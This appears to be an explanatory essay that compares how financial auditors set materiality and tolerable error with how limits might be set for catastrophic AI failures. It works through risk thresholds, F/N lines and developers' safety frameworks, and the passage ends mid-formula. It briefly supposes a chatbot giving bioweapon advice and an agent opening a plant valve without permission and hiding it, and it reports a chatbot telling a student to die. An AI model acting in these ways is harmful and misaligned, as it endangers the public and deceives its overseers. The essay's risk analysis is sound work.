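# Materiality and tolerable error when a single AI failure can be catastrophic

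## How financial auditors decide which errors matter

Materiality is the principle financial auditors use to decide which errors in a company's accounts matter. An auditor can find mistakes in the accounts and still approve them if the mistakes together stay below a threshold the auditor has set for that company. People who audit advanced AI systems must also decide how much failure to accept, but a single failure of some systems could cause mass death or irreversible damage. Accountants have had decades to work out their answer, which is easiest to follow on ordinary accounts.

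### What an audit opinion claims

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, which set out what the company owns, owes, earned and spent. Investors and lenders rely on these statements but usually cannot check them. An auditor, who must be independent of the company, examines the statements and gives an opinion on them. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the rules for audits, called the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) publishes them, and regulators in some countries, including the UK and Ireland, issue them with local changes.

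Under IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, the auditor gives an opinion on whether managers prepared the financial statements "in all material respects" according to the accounting rules. A favourable opinion does not assure readers that the company will survive, that its managers run it well, or that every figure is right. A misstatement is any difference between what the statements report and what the accounting rules require, whether it comes from error or fraud. Auditors have no duty to find misstatements that are immaterial to the statements as a whole.

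Auditors allow some error mainly because people use accounts to make decisions, and an error too small to change anyone's decision does little harm. Many figures in a set of accounts also have no single correct value. A company has to estimate how many of its customers will never pay, for instance, and careful accountants can reach different estimates from the same facts. IFAC acknowledges that extra auditing cannot remove this variability. Users also expect an opinion within a reasonable time and at a reasonable price, which limits how much auditors can check.

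### Setting the limits

*International Standard on Auditing 320* (ISA 320), the standard on materiality, treats a misstatement as material if, alone or together with others, it "could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of users". The auditor considers the needs of users as a group and ignores the special needs of any one investor. The auditor may also assume that users know something about business, read the statements with care, and understand that auditors work to a level of materiality. Some small misstatements matter because of their nature, but the auditor starts by setting a numerical threshold for materiality.

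The auditor sets overall materiality by choosing a benchmark from the accounts and taking a percentage of it. Profit is a common benchmark for a manufacturer, because its investors tend to watch profit. ISA 320 gives 5 percent of profit before tax as an example of what an auditor might consider appropriate for a manufacturer, and 1 percent of revenue or total expenses for a not-for-profit body. For a manufacturer with a profit before tax of $100 million, 5 percent gives an overall materiality of $5 million. This assumes that an investor who would buy the shares at a reported profit of $100 million would also buy them if the true figure were $97 million, but might think again at $94 million.

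The 5 percent is a convention that the standard does not support with any calculation, and auditors may go higher or lower. They also choose different benchmarks. In *Communicating judgements on materiality and the scope of group audits*, a study by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), academics analysed 396 auditors' reports from 2021. Among the largest listed companies, 46 percent of reports used a profit figure adjusted for items such as exceptional costs. For property companies, auditors tended to use equity or total assets. In the FRC's *Determining materiality for small and medium-sized entities (SMEs)*, practitioners described a tension between the judgement that the standard calls for and the fixed percentage ranges in most firms' manuals. Those ranges suit large companies better than small ones, and the FRC (2026) noted that they can create needless work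 in audits of small companies. The IAASB intends to start revising ISA 320 in 2027 and finish in 2029, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026).

Auditors plan their tests using a limit lower than overall materiality, called performance materiality. If overall materiality is $5 million, an auditor who looked only for single errors of that size would pass a company with six errors of $1 million each, and would leave no allowance for errors that the tests miss. Let *M* be overall materiality, *K* the total of known errors that managers leave uncorrected, and *U* the total of errors that nobody has found. The auditor sets performance materiality to keep the probability that *K* + *U* exceeds *M* acceptably low. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 320* (2025) calls this probability "aggregation risk".

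The manufacturer's auditor might set performance materiality at $3.5 million, or 70 percent of the overall figure, leaving a $1.5 million margin for undetected errors. This is again a judgment rather than the result of a formula, and it draws on the auditor's knowledge of the company, including errors found in earlier years. In the FRC's sample, 75 percent was the most common choice, though one firm used 50 percent in more than a third of its reports.

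The auditor then uses this limit to set one for the part of the accounts under test, such as inventory or unpaid customer bills. This is called the tolerable error, or the "tolerable misstatement" when it is an amount of money. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the standard on sampling, it may equal performance materiality or be lower. For example, an auditor might allow $3 million for inventory and $2.5 million for customer bills. Together these limits exceed $3.5 million, which is safe only if the accounts are unlikely to be wrong by their full limits in the same direction at once. In *AS 2315*, the US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), tells auditors to examine individually any item for which the risk of relying on a sample is not justified, such as an item that could exceed the limit on its own.

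### Adding up what the auditor finds

During testing, the auditor keeps a running list of errors. The UK version of ISA 450, the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025), requires the list to include every misstatement except those that are "clearly trivial", meaning far smaller than material and harmless even in combination. If the auditor is unsure whether an error is clearly trivial, it goes on the list. For the manufacturer, the auditor might treat errors below $200,000 as clearly trivial.

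Suppose the auditor finds four errors, all of which make profit look too high.

| Error | Kind | Profit overstated by | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December sales that belong in January | Factual | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |
| Allowance for unpaid customer bills too low | Judgmental | $1.6 million | $3.0 million |
| Inventory valued too high | Projected | $1.3 million | $4.3 million |
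| Supplier bills missing from the accounts | Factual | $1.2 million | $5.5 million |

The labels come from ISA 450. A factual misstatement is beyond doubt, while a judgmental one comes from an estimate or accounting choice that the auditor considers unreasonable. A projected misstatement is the auditor's estimate of the misstatement in a whole population, based on a sample. Here the auditor checked every twentieth item of inventory, found $65,000 of overvaluation, and multiplied by 20 to get $1.3 million, well under the $3 million limit for inventory. If the projection had been $2.8 million, the auditor could not have relied on it, because the true figure might easily have been above the limit.

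None of the four errors comes near $5 million, or even $3.5 million. But after the inventory test, the errors found so far total $4.3 million. Under ISA 450, the auditor has to reconsider the audit plan when the total approaches materiality, because undetected errors could push it above that level. The auditor then tests more supplier bills and finds the fourth error.

Next the auditor asks the managers to correct every error on the list, including the small ones, because uncorrected errors can build up over several years and distort later accounts. If the managers refuse, the auditor must find out why and consider their reasons when judging the accounts, because a refusal can be a sign of bias. If they agree to go through the inventory themselves and fix what they find, the auditor tests it again for remaining errors.

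Before judging the uncorrected misstatements, the auditor checks that the $5 million threshold still fits the company's actual results. If the year had ended with a profit of $80 million, 5 percent would be only $4 million. The auditor then judges the misstatements, first individually and then together. Errors can offset each other only to a limited extent. If a company overstates its sales and expenses by $8 million each, its profit is correct, but its statements are still materially wrong.

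Suppose the managers correct the December sales and the missing supplier bills. That leaves $2.9 million of uncorrected error, with $2.1 million of room for anything the tests missed. If the remaining errors are not material by their nature, the auditor can issue an unmodified (clean) opinion. The company's board learns of the uncorrected errors, but outside readers of the accounts ordinarily do not.

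If the managers refuse to correct anything, the total stays at $5.5 million and the accounts are materially misstated, even though no single error was large enough to make them so. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), issued by the Irish Auditing and Accounting Supervisory Authority (IAASA), bases the auditor's opinion on whether the misstatements are "pervasive". Misstatements are pervasive if, for example, they spread beyond specific items in the accounts, or are confined to a few items that make up a substantial part of the whole. Four identifiable errors worth 5.5 percent of profit probably are not pervasive, so the auditor would give a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts are fair "except for" the matters described, and would quantify those matters. For pervasive misstatements, the auditor gives an adverse opinion, which states that the accounts do not present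 the company's position fairly. If the auditor cannot get enough evidence, and the possible undetected errors could be both material and pervasive, the auditor disclaims an opinion or, in some cases, withdraws from the audit.

### Amounts of error and rates of control failure

Besides dollar limits on errors, auditors set limits on how often a company's internal controls may fail. A control is a routine safeguard, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment above $10,000. To test that rule, the auditor samples these payments and counts those without approval. The "tolerable rate of deviation" is the highest failure rate the auditor will accept while still relying on the control as planned.

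These rates can look high. As an illustration, the PCAOB suggests 5 percent or less when the auditor relies heavily on the control and on the sample, and 10 percent or more when the auditor relies less on the control or has other tests of it. Auditors can accept such rates because a control failure is usually not itself an error in the accounts. A payment without a signature may still be genuine and correctly recorded. Misstatements should therefore be rarer than control failures, and the auditor also tests the amounts separately. When it takes two or more controls together to reduce a risk, the auditor treats them as one procedure and evaluates their failures in combination.

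An auditor who accepts a 5 percent failure rate in approvals has not accepted a 5 percent error in payments. The failure rate also doesn't show how large the affected payments are, since one missing approval in a hundred could concern $12,000 or $12 million.

### Reasonable assurance

Materiality concerns error in the accounts. Auditors also tolerate some risk that their own conclusion is wrong. Audit risk is the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated financial statements. Auditors collect evidence until that risk is acceptably low. They then have reasonable assurance, which IFAC defines as a "high, but not absolute" level of assurance.

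IFAC attaches no number to "acceptably low". The PCAOB does offer a simple model that some auditors use for planning:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR, or audit risk, is the chance the auditor will accept of missing a material error in one part of the accounts. IR is how likely that part is to contain a material error before any controls, and CR is the chance that the company's controls miss such an error. AP is the chance that the auditor's broader checks, such as comparing figures and trends, also miss it, and TD is the chance that detailed testing misses it as well. With AR at 5 percent, IR at its maximum of 1, CR at 50 percent and AP at 30 percent, TD is 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33 percent. The auditor can accept a one-in-three chance that detailed testing misses a material error because the controls and broader checks should catch most errors first. If the auditor can't rely on either,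 TD falls to 5 percent and the auditor has to test much more.

The inputs to the audit risk model are judgements, and the PCAOB warns that the model leaves things out. The model is also easy to misuse, because AP and TD are each the chance of missing an error that the earlier layers have already missed. An auditor who rates each layer as if it stood alone will underestimate audit risk whenever one cause, such as collusion among managers, defeats several layers at once.

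An audit can always miss a material misstatement, because managers may withhold information, fraudsters may forge documents, and auditors have no power to search a company's premises. IFAC therefore does not treat the later discovery of a material misstatement as proof, by itself, that the auditor broke the standards. But difficulty and cost do not excuse weak evidence or the omission of a test that has no substitute. The PCAOB justifies accepting some uncertainty by comparing the cost and time of examining all the data with the harm that could follow from a wrong decision based on a sample. If that comparison does not justify the uncertainty, the only alternative is to examine all the data.

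### Three terms from AI safety

In work on catastrophic AI risk, a safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Uplift is how much using a model increases a person's ability to cause harm, such as how much closer a novice could get to making a biological weapon with the model's help than without it.

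## Why adding up errors fails when one failure is the catastrophe

The manufacturer's auditor could add four errors together, compare the total with $5 million and ask the managers for corrections. That procedure rests on five assumptions:

- Errors share a unit, so the auditor can add them.
- No single error is so large that the rest stop mattering.
- Managers can correct the errors that the auditor finds.
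- Past records give a fair idea of how much error to expect.
- The people whom an error would hurt are the people who use the report.

Company accounts mostly satisfy these assumptions, so auditors seldom have to defend them. Two hypothetical AI failures fit them less well. In one, a chatbot gives a user sound advice on making a biological weapon. In the other, an AI agent (a system that acts on its own, such as by operating equipment) opens a valve at a chemical plant and releases toxic gas over a nearby town.

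### Adding unlike harms

Every error on the manufacturer's list is measured in dollars. An AI auditor's list might contain a wrong answer about tax, a leaked phone number, a racist remark and the weapons advice, and counting these as four errors treats them as equally serious. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that the harms from advanced AI range from economic loss and physical injury to violations of rights and a general loss of trust, and that these may seem impossible to put on one scale. Other industries do combine unlike risks, for example by weighting each one, or by accepting a worse risk in one place in return for an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues found little research on whether such methods suit advanced AI, and they leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole system unacceptable.

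Averages can also hide the worst failure. For this reason, AI auditors in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) measure leaks of personal information separately for each type of information instead of pooling them. Their clients and regulators want to know the worst thing the audit found and how bad it is.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest stating limits for different dangers in the same terms, such as expected deaths or economic damage. The weapons advice and the gas release could then be listed in a common unit, but an auditor would need a probability and a severity for each. The manufacturer's auditor could add $1.4 million to $1.6 million without estimating any probabilities.

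### When one failure outweighs the rest

Suppose an AI company's products make ten million errors a year, each costing a customer $1. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a product causes a $1 trillion loss.

| | Small errors | Catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency | 10 million a year | 1 in 10,000 chance a year |
| Cost of each | $1 | $1 trillion |
| Expected cost per year | $10 million | $100 million |
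| Cost in a typical year | $10 million | Nothing |

In almost every year, an auditor who adds up the recorded errors gets $10 million, so the company passes if the limit is $20 million. Yet the expected cost of the catastrophe is ten times that of the small errors. Because the catastrophe happens in only one year out of 10,000 on average, an auditor who went through ten years of records would have a 99.9 percent chance of finding no sign of it.

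A company that relied on the recorded total would also spend its safety budget badly. Eliminating every small error would save $10 million a year, while cutting the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 20,000 would save an expected $50 million. Yet reducing that chance would almost certainly leave the recorded total unchanged.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, compare weight with wealth. Nobody weighs more than about ten average adults, so one person hardly affects the total weight of a crowd. But one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined. Weight has "thin tails", meaning that extreme values are too rare and too mild to dominate a total, while wealth has "fat tails", meaning that a single case can make up most of it.

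There is a precise version of this for a broad class of fat-tailed distributions. Let *X*₁ to *X*ₙ be independent losses from the same distribution. For a very large amount *x*,

P(*X*₁ + … + *X*ₙ > *x*) ≈ P(the largest single loss > *x*)

If the total is enormous, the likely cause is one enormous loss. Mathematicians call this the principle of one large jump. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) uses it to distinguish ordinary models of ruin, in which small shocks build up, from catastrophic ones, in which a single shock is enough. Performance materiality protects against the build-up of small shocks. The manufacturer's auditor kept a margin of $1.5 million for undetected errors, but no such margin could absorb a loss 200,000 times overall materiality.

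Financial auditors can examine large items individually because the ledger shows which items are large before testing starts. A chat log does not record how many people each answer could kill, so it does not show auditors which answers to examine individually.

The two AI failures differ in how far the harm could spread. Taleb and colleagues include pandemics among their fat-tailed examples, so a contagious weapon could cause harm with no obvious ceiling. The number of people downwind limits the harm from one gas release. That limit weakens if hundreds of plants use agents built on the same model, because one flaw could then cause accidents at many of them. Taleb and colleagues argue that this kind of dependence turns thin tails into fat ones.

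### Corrections that come too late

A company's accounts are still a draft when the auditor works on them. Managers can change an inventory figure before any investor sees it, and if an error remains, they can publish corrected accounts later.

Similarly, if an auditor gets the chatbot to give the weapons advice during testing before release, the developer can still fix the flaw. Once the chatbot is public, the developer can repair it and ban the user, but can't take the advice back. Repair also becomes unreliable if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that people with unrestricted access can copy a model and remove its safety layers.

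The weapons advice leaves some time to intervene, because its user still has to obtain materials, make the weapon and release it, and someone may notice. With the gas release, people may die within minutes of the agent's action, so a correction helps only if it comes before the valve opens, for example when a person has to approve the action.

### Records that contain no catastrophes

Auditors use errors from earlier years to judge how much error to expect in this one. For many AI risks there is no comparable history. Anterola and colleagues calculate the risk of deliberate misuse as

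risk = *N* × *P* × *H*

where *N* is the number of attempted attacks a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *H* the harm from each success. For cyberattacks, analysts have some data on all three. The data are rough: Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion for yearly cybercrime damage worldwide, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. But new breach reports can show that an estimate was wrong.

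For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues treat *N* as effectively zero in the modern era, and nobody has observed *P* for the whole sequence of steps. *H* is a hypothetical number of casualties. Experts can estimate the chance of success at each step, and careful questioning can improve those estimates, but there are no outcomes to check them against. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly concluded when assessing its own safeguards that nobody can yet quantify the risk of AI-assisted chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from solid real-world statistics.

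An agent's developer can collect plenty of data on minor mishaps, such as deleted files and mistaken purchases, but this data is useful evidence about disasters only if disasters have the same causes. Taleb and colleagues cite the 2008 financial crash as a warning. Economic data had looked stable since the 1980s, which reassured people who relied on past statistics, while financial firms were becoming more dependent on one another.

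The invented company has the same problem. The example assumes a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year, but a real auditor would have to estimate that chance. If it were actually 1 in 1,000, the expected cost would be $1 billion a year instead of $100 million, and ten years of records would still have a 99 percent chance of showing no catastrophe.

### Harm to people who never see the report

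Investors use audited accounts to decide whether to buy or sell shares, and the definition of materiality depends on those decisions. The people living near the chemical plant make no such decision and may never have heard of the company that built the agent.

Company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) provide some evidence of what happens when investors' interests decide which AI risks companies report. The SEC requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these disclosures with public records of harm from AI. For 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after, it checked whether the company responsible had disclosed that type of risk. In half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed it either before or after. Filings covered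 the risk type for 67 percent of system failures, such as malfunctions and security breaches, but for only 2 percent of harms to social systems, such as damage to public information or democratic processes.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Filings by Google's parent, Alphabet, covered the first type of risk but not the second. The share of incidents that companies missed depends on how finely one sorts the risks. It fell from 50 to 26 percent when Allmendinger and colleagues counted the disclosure of any AI harm as a match. The study also covers only harms that have already happened, so it can't show how companies would report a catastrophe that has not yet occurred.

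Some companies argue that they need to consider only investors' interests, because harm to others eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. Allmendinger and colleagues call this view financial materiality. The alternative, impact materiality, also counts harm to outsiders that never costs the company anything. A catastrophe could bankrupt the company, so it would count under financial materiality, but the harm would be undervalued because shareholders can lose no more than their stake. If the invented company is worth $100 billion, a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of ruin costs its owners an expected $10 million a year, while the expected cost to everyone is $100 million a year.

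### Errors that matter whatever their size

Financial auditors have a good reply to part of this, because they treat some small errors as material because of their nature. The best-known US statement of this principle is the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99, 1999), which gives the views of the SEC's staff and is not a formal rule.

The bulletin opens with a company whose misstatements together raise its net income by 4 percent. Because no item is wrong by more than 5 percent, the managers and the auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial. The staff accept a 5 percent threshold as a first step in judging materiality, but write that relying on such a threshold alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

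They then list circumstances that can make a small misstatement material. It might turn a loss into a profit, hide a change in a trend, keep the company within the terms of a loan, raise the managers' bonuses or conceal an unlawful transaction. A $100,000 error is trivial for the manufacturer with its $100 million profit. If the true result were a loss of $40,000, the same error would let the company report a profit of $60,000, which would matter to many investors.

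Whether an error is deliberate also matters. Managers who deliberately misstate earnings by a small amount presumably expect investors to notice the difference, which is evidence that the amount is material. Deliberate errors can break the law on keeping accurate records even if they are immaterial. US law also requires auditors to make sure the audit committee knows about any illegal act they discover, material or not, unless it is clearly inconsequential.

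Under ISA 320, auditors can also set a lower materiality level for sensitive parts of the accounts, such as managers' pay or dealings with related companies.

An AI auditor could use all of this. The weapons advice would count as a serious failure even if it were one answer in ten million and nobody acted on it. A missing safeguard would also count. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports such a lapse, which an auditor could treat as serious by nature without first counting harmful answers. An agent that opened the valve without permission and then hid what it had done would have failed gravely even if the pipe were empty.

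But auditors can judge an error by its nature only after someone has found it. In the 2009 text of ISA 320, the IAASB conceded that it is "not practicable to design audit procedures" to detect misstatements that are material solely because of their nature. The smaller the error that matters, the more items auditors have to test, and if an error matters at any size, they would have to check every transaction. Financial auditors therefore plan their tests around amounts and consider the nature of the errors they find.

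This gap is tolerable in accounting because most errors that matter there are also large. In AI, the failure that matters most may be a single answer among millions, and auditors who planned their tests around common errors would probably miss it. AI auditors do have the advantage that biology experts can write dangerous questions in advance and put them to the chatbot thousands of times, whereas fraud can take almost any form and the people who commit it try to hide it. It would be much harder to list every irreversible action that an agent with access to a plant's controls could take.

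Under SAB 99, materiality still depends only on what matters to investors. The SEC staff use "qualitative" to mean circumstances that affect how investors evaluate the accounts, and they leave aside whether events might matter to investors for non-financial reasons. Qualitative materiality preserves the principle that some failures matter at any size or frequency, but it doesn't provide a way to find those failures, undo them or count the harm to people other than investors.

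### Why the answer isn't zero

If one failure can outweigh everything else, one response is to require that its probability be zero. Taleb and colleagues argue for something close to this in cases of ruin, meaning harm that is widespread and permanent, such as human extinction. Because the loss continues forever, they treat it as infinite. Multiplying an infinite loss by any probability above zero still gives an infinite expected loss, so no benefit can justify the risk.

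They also argue that small risks of ruin add up. If each exposure carries a probability *p* of ruin, the chance of ruin after *n* exposures is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10 percent after 1,000 exposures, 63 percent after 10,000 and 95 percent after 30,000. Someone who accepts the risk once because it is small has the same reason to accept it again. Taleb and colleagues would therefore require anyone proposing a potentially ruinous activity to show with near-certainty that it is safe. Waiting for evidence of harm would not help, because the ruin would already have happened by the time the evidence appeared.

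Taleb and colleagues apply this argument only to ruin on a global scale, and they consider the harm from nuclear energy too limited to qualify. By that standard, even the gas release calls for ordinary risk management. A weapon that started a pandemic might qualify. The arithmetic also assumes that *p* stays the same. If the risk started at 1 in 10,000 and safety improvements halved it with every exposure, the total chance of ruin would stay below 2 in 10,000 however long the activity went on.

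The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that strong forms of precaution give no guidance, because every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk. A chatbot that refused every question about biology would turn away vaccine researchers as well as terrorists. If its help could prevent a natural pandemic, not releasing the chatbot might also carry a small risk of ruin, and there would then be an infinite cost on each side. Sunstein's objection doesn't show that any particular AI system is worth its risk, but it does mean that whoever decides has to compare probabilities, which a rule of zero was supposed to make unnecessary. Taleb and colleagues themselves accept a tolerance above zero when they treat some risks as "practically of probability zero" because the earth has survived billions of years of natural variation, a far longer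 record than AI has.

Koessler and colleagues note that any company deploying an advanced AI system accepts some risk. In their view, companies may set limits that are too strict if they consider only whether a capability could lead to disaster and not how likely that is. Disaster may be unlikely because attackers lack access to the model or because society has improved its defences.

Anthropic instructs Claude never to give "significant uplift" to an attack with biological weapons, whatever the user's reasons. A developer can adopt an absolute rule like this without claiming that the model will never break it, just as a company can forbid all unapproved payments and still expect to find a few.

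The number of failures an auditor could accept depends heavily on what stands between a failure and the harm. A single output seldom causes a catastrophe by itself. The weapons advice resembles a payment without a signature, in that a safeguard has failed but harm follows only if other things go wrong as well. If society accepted a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that a chatbot's advice leads to a biological attack, and one such answer in a million led to an attack, the chatbot could give about 100 such answers a year. If the same limit applied to deaths from the chemical plant, and half of all wrongful valve openings killed someone, the agent could open the valve wrongly only about once in 5,000 years. The chatbot's limit also depends on the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody can check against experience.

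## Numerical limits on catastrophic risk, and how to divide them

The limits for the chatbot and the chemical plant both started from an invented figure, an accepted chance of 1 in 10,000 a year. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous technologies have to choose actual figures. They often express these as risk thresholds, which set how likely a harm of a given severity is allowed to be. Unlike a financial auditor's materiality threshold, which is a single amount of money, a risk threshold has to specify a severity, a likelihood and a unit of exposure, such as a year or an hour of flight.

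### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

For US aircraft, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues take this figure from 1988 guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts it to one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. The number of failures per year still depends on how much people fly. At exactly that rate, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would average one such failure every 20 years.

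Nuclear regulators also limit events that come before the harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for serious damage to a reactor's core. Core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone, because the containment building may hold the radioactive material, so regulators can accept it more often than deaths. Financial auditors similarly accept more missing approvals than wrong payments. Analysts estimate the probability of core damage by listing the sequences of events that could lead to it and working out the probability of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying this method to AI.

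Koessler and colleagues report that the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, in its 2020 guidance, uses two figures to divide the risk of deaths among the public into three bands.

| Risk of death to a member of the public | Band | What the operator must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | Unacceptable, or intolerable | Reduce the risk, whatever the cost, or stop |
| Between the two figures | Tolerable | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
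| Below 1 in a million per plant-year | Broadly acceptable | Usually nothing further |

The duty in the middle band, known as ALARP, goes back to the UK's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. An operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next safeguard would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. For the invented AI company, halving the chance of a $1 trillion loss was worth an expected $50 million a year, so it would reject a $60 million-a-year safeguard under ordinary analysis. Under ALARP it would have to buy that safeguard, though it could refuse one that cost $5 billion. Critics say the test is vague and can stifle innovation and make operators harmfully cautious.

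Financial auditors also ask managers to correct small errors, but managers can refuse if the total stays below materiality. Under ALARP, an operator in the middle band can't justify leaving a risk as it is just by showing that it falls below the upper limit.

### Lower limits for larger disasters

Many regulators limit the risk of death to any one person to 1 in a million a year. They often set separate limits for single events that kill many people, and they can draw these as a line on an F/N diagram, which plots the frequency of events (*F*) against the number of deaths (*N*). A simple version of the line is

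*F* = *C* / *N*ᵃ

where *C* sets how strict the limit is overall and the exponent *a* sets how quickly it tightens as deaths rise. The table starts from an invented limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for events that kill 10 people.

| Deaths in one event | Highest yearly chance if *a* = 1 | Highest yearly chance if *a* = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
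| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 trillion |

When *a* is 1, every row has one expected death per thousand years. When *a* is 2, the regulator accepts fewer expected deaths from large disasters than from small ones. People who think a disaster killing 1,000 is worse than 1,000 separate deaths would choose the steeper line. Either line becomes extremely strict if an AI auditor extends it to a pandemic.

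Real limits differ widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the maximum acceptable yearly chance of an event killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million, under British limits on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels.

Part of the reason may be how regulators choose their figures. Koessler and colleagues found that most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Some looked at risks people already accept, such as driving. Few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Maritime regulators did, by estimating aviation's economic benefit per death it causes and applying that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because the regulators measured benefit by company revenue, which would miss much of the value of a scientific advance. So these limits are partly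 conventions, like the auditor's 5 percent of profit, although a public authority chose them.

### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues argued for AI risk thresholds in 2024. One of their examples limits how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. This is a limit on marginal risk, the risk that the system adds to a baseline. They want marginal risk measured in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

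Whoever sets the limit also has to choose the baseline and the period. If each company counts its rivals' future models as part of the baseline, each can justify reckless behaviour by pointing to the others. A 12-month period suits company planning but would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

Koessler and colleagues would use the limit mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would map the steps from a model's abilities to mass harm and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level would become the threshold, which the company can test for more reliably than it can estimate risk.

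Campos and colleagues go further and say developers should halt development if they cannot stay within the limit. They would prefer to define the limit as probability multiplied by severity, per unit of time. Where severity is hard to measure, they would limit the probability of a described scenario, such as allowing no more than a 10 percent chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. To show how a limit could lead to a safeguard, they give a fictional example in which a developer whose model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, must reach a certain level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year.

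A limit on probability multiplied by severity treats a 1 percent chance of losing $500 million the same as a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $500 billion, because both have an expected cost of $5 million. A developer held only to that limit could exchange one risk for the other. A line on an F/N diagram avoids this by setting a separate limit for each size of disaster.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on an expert discussion of a common standard, convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by their chance of causing a stated amount of harm, with safeguards attached to each tier. For example, a 1 percent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 percent chance unacceptable. The paper recommends starting with cyberattacks, because incidents are already reported and minor attacks will probably come before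 major ones. Where the margin of error is too wide to use probabilities, it proposes defining the tiers by scenarios, with the full disaster as the top tier and partial versions below it.

All three groups think that governments, and not AI companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Whether developers have adopted a limit

No AI developer appears to have adopted a numerical limit on the likelihood of catastrophic harm by late 2026. Campos and colleagues knew of none in February 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers, and none scored as high as 25 percent on defining how much risk the developer would tolerate. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), a comparison of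 AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, noted that some companies' leaders spoke openly about existential risk but had not produced quantitative safety plans. In 2026 Ziosi and colleagues found that developers still mostly used capability thresholds.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had published numbers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), xAI's models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. These are failure rates on tests, like the auditor's tolerable rate of deviation. They don't limit how likely a catastrophe may be.

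OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer. OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. The framework also gives figures for severity: the risks it covers include single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But its risk tiers describe what a model can do and don't set a maximum probability for such an incident. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* bases its thresholds on how much a model would contribute to a catastrophic scenario.

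### Dividing a limit among pathways

Suppose a government allowed each developer a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe. An auditor could not test a chatbot against that figure directly, because it covers every way the developer's models could cause a catastrophe. The auditor would first have to divide it, as the manufacturer's auditor divided $5 million into separate limits for inventory and customer bills.

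Let *L* be the ceiling, *m* the share held back as a margin, and *k* the number of pathways to catastrophe. An equal split gives each pathway a limit of

*l* = *L* × (1 − *m*) / *k*

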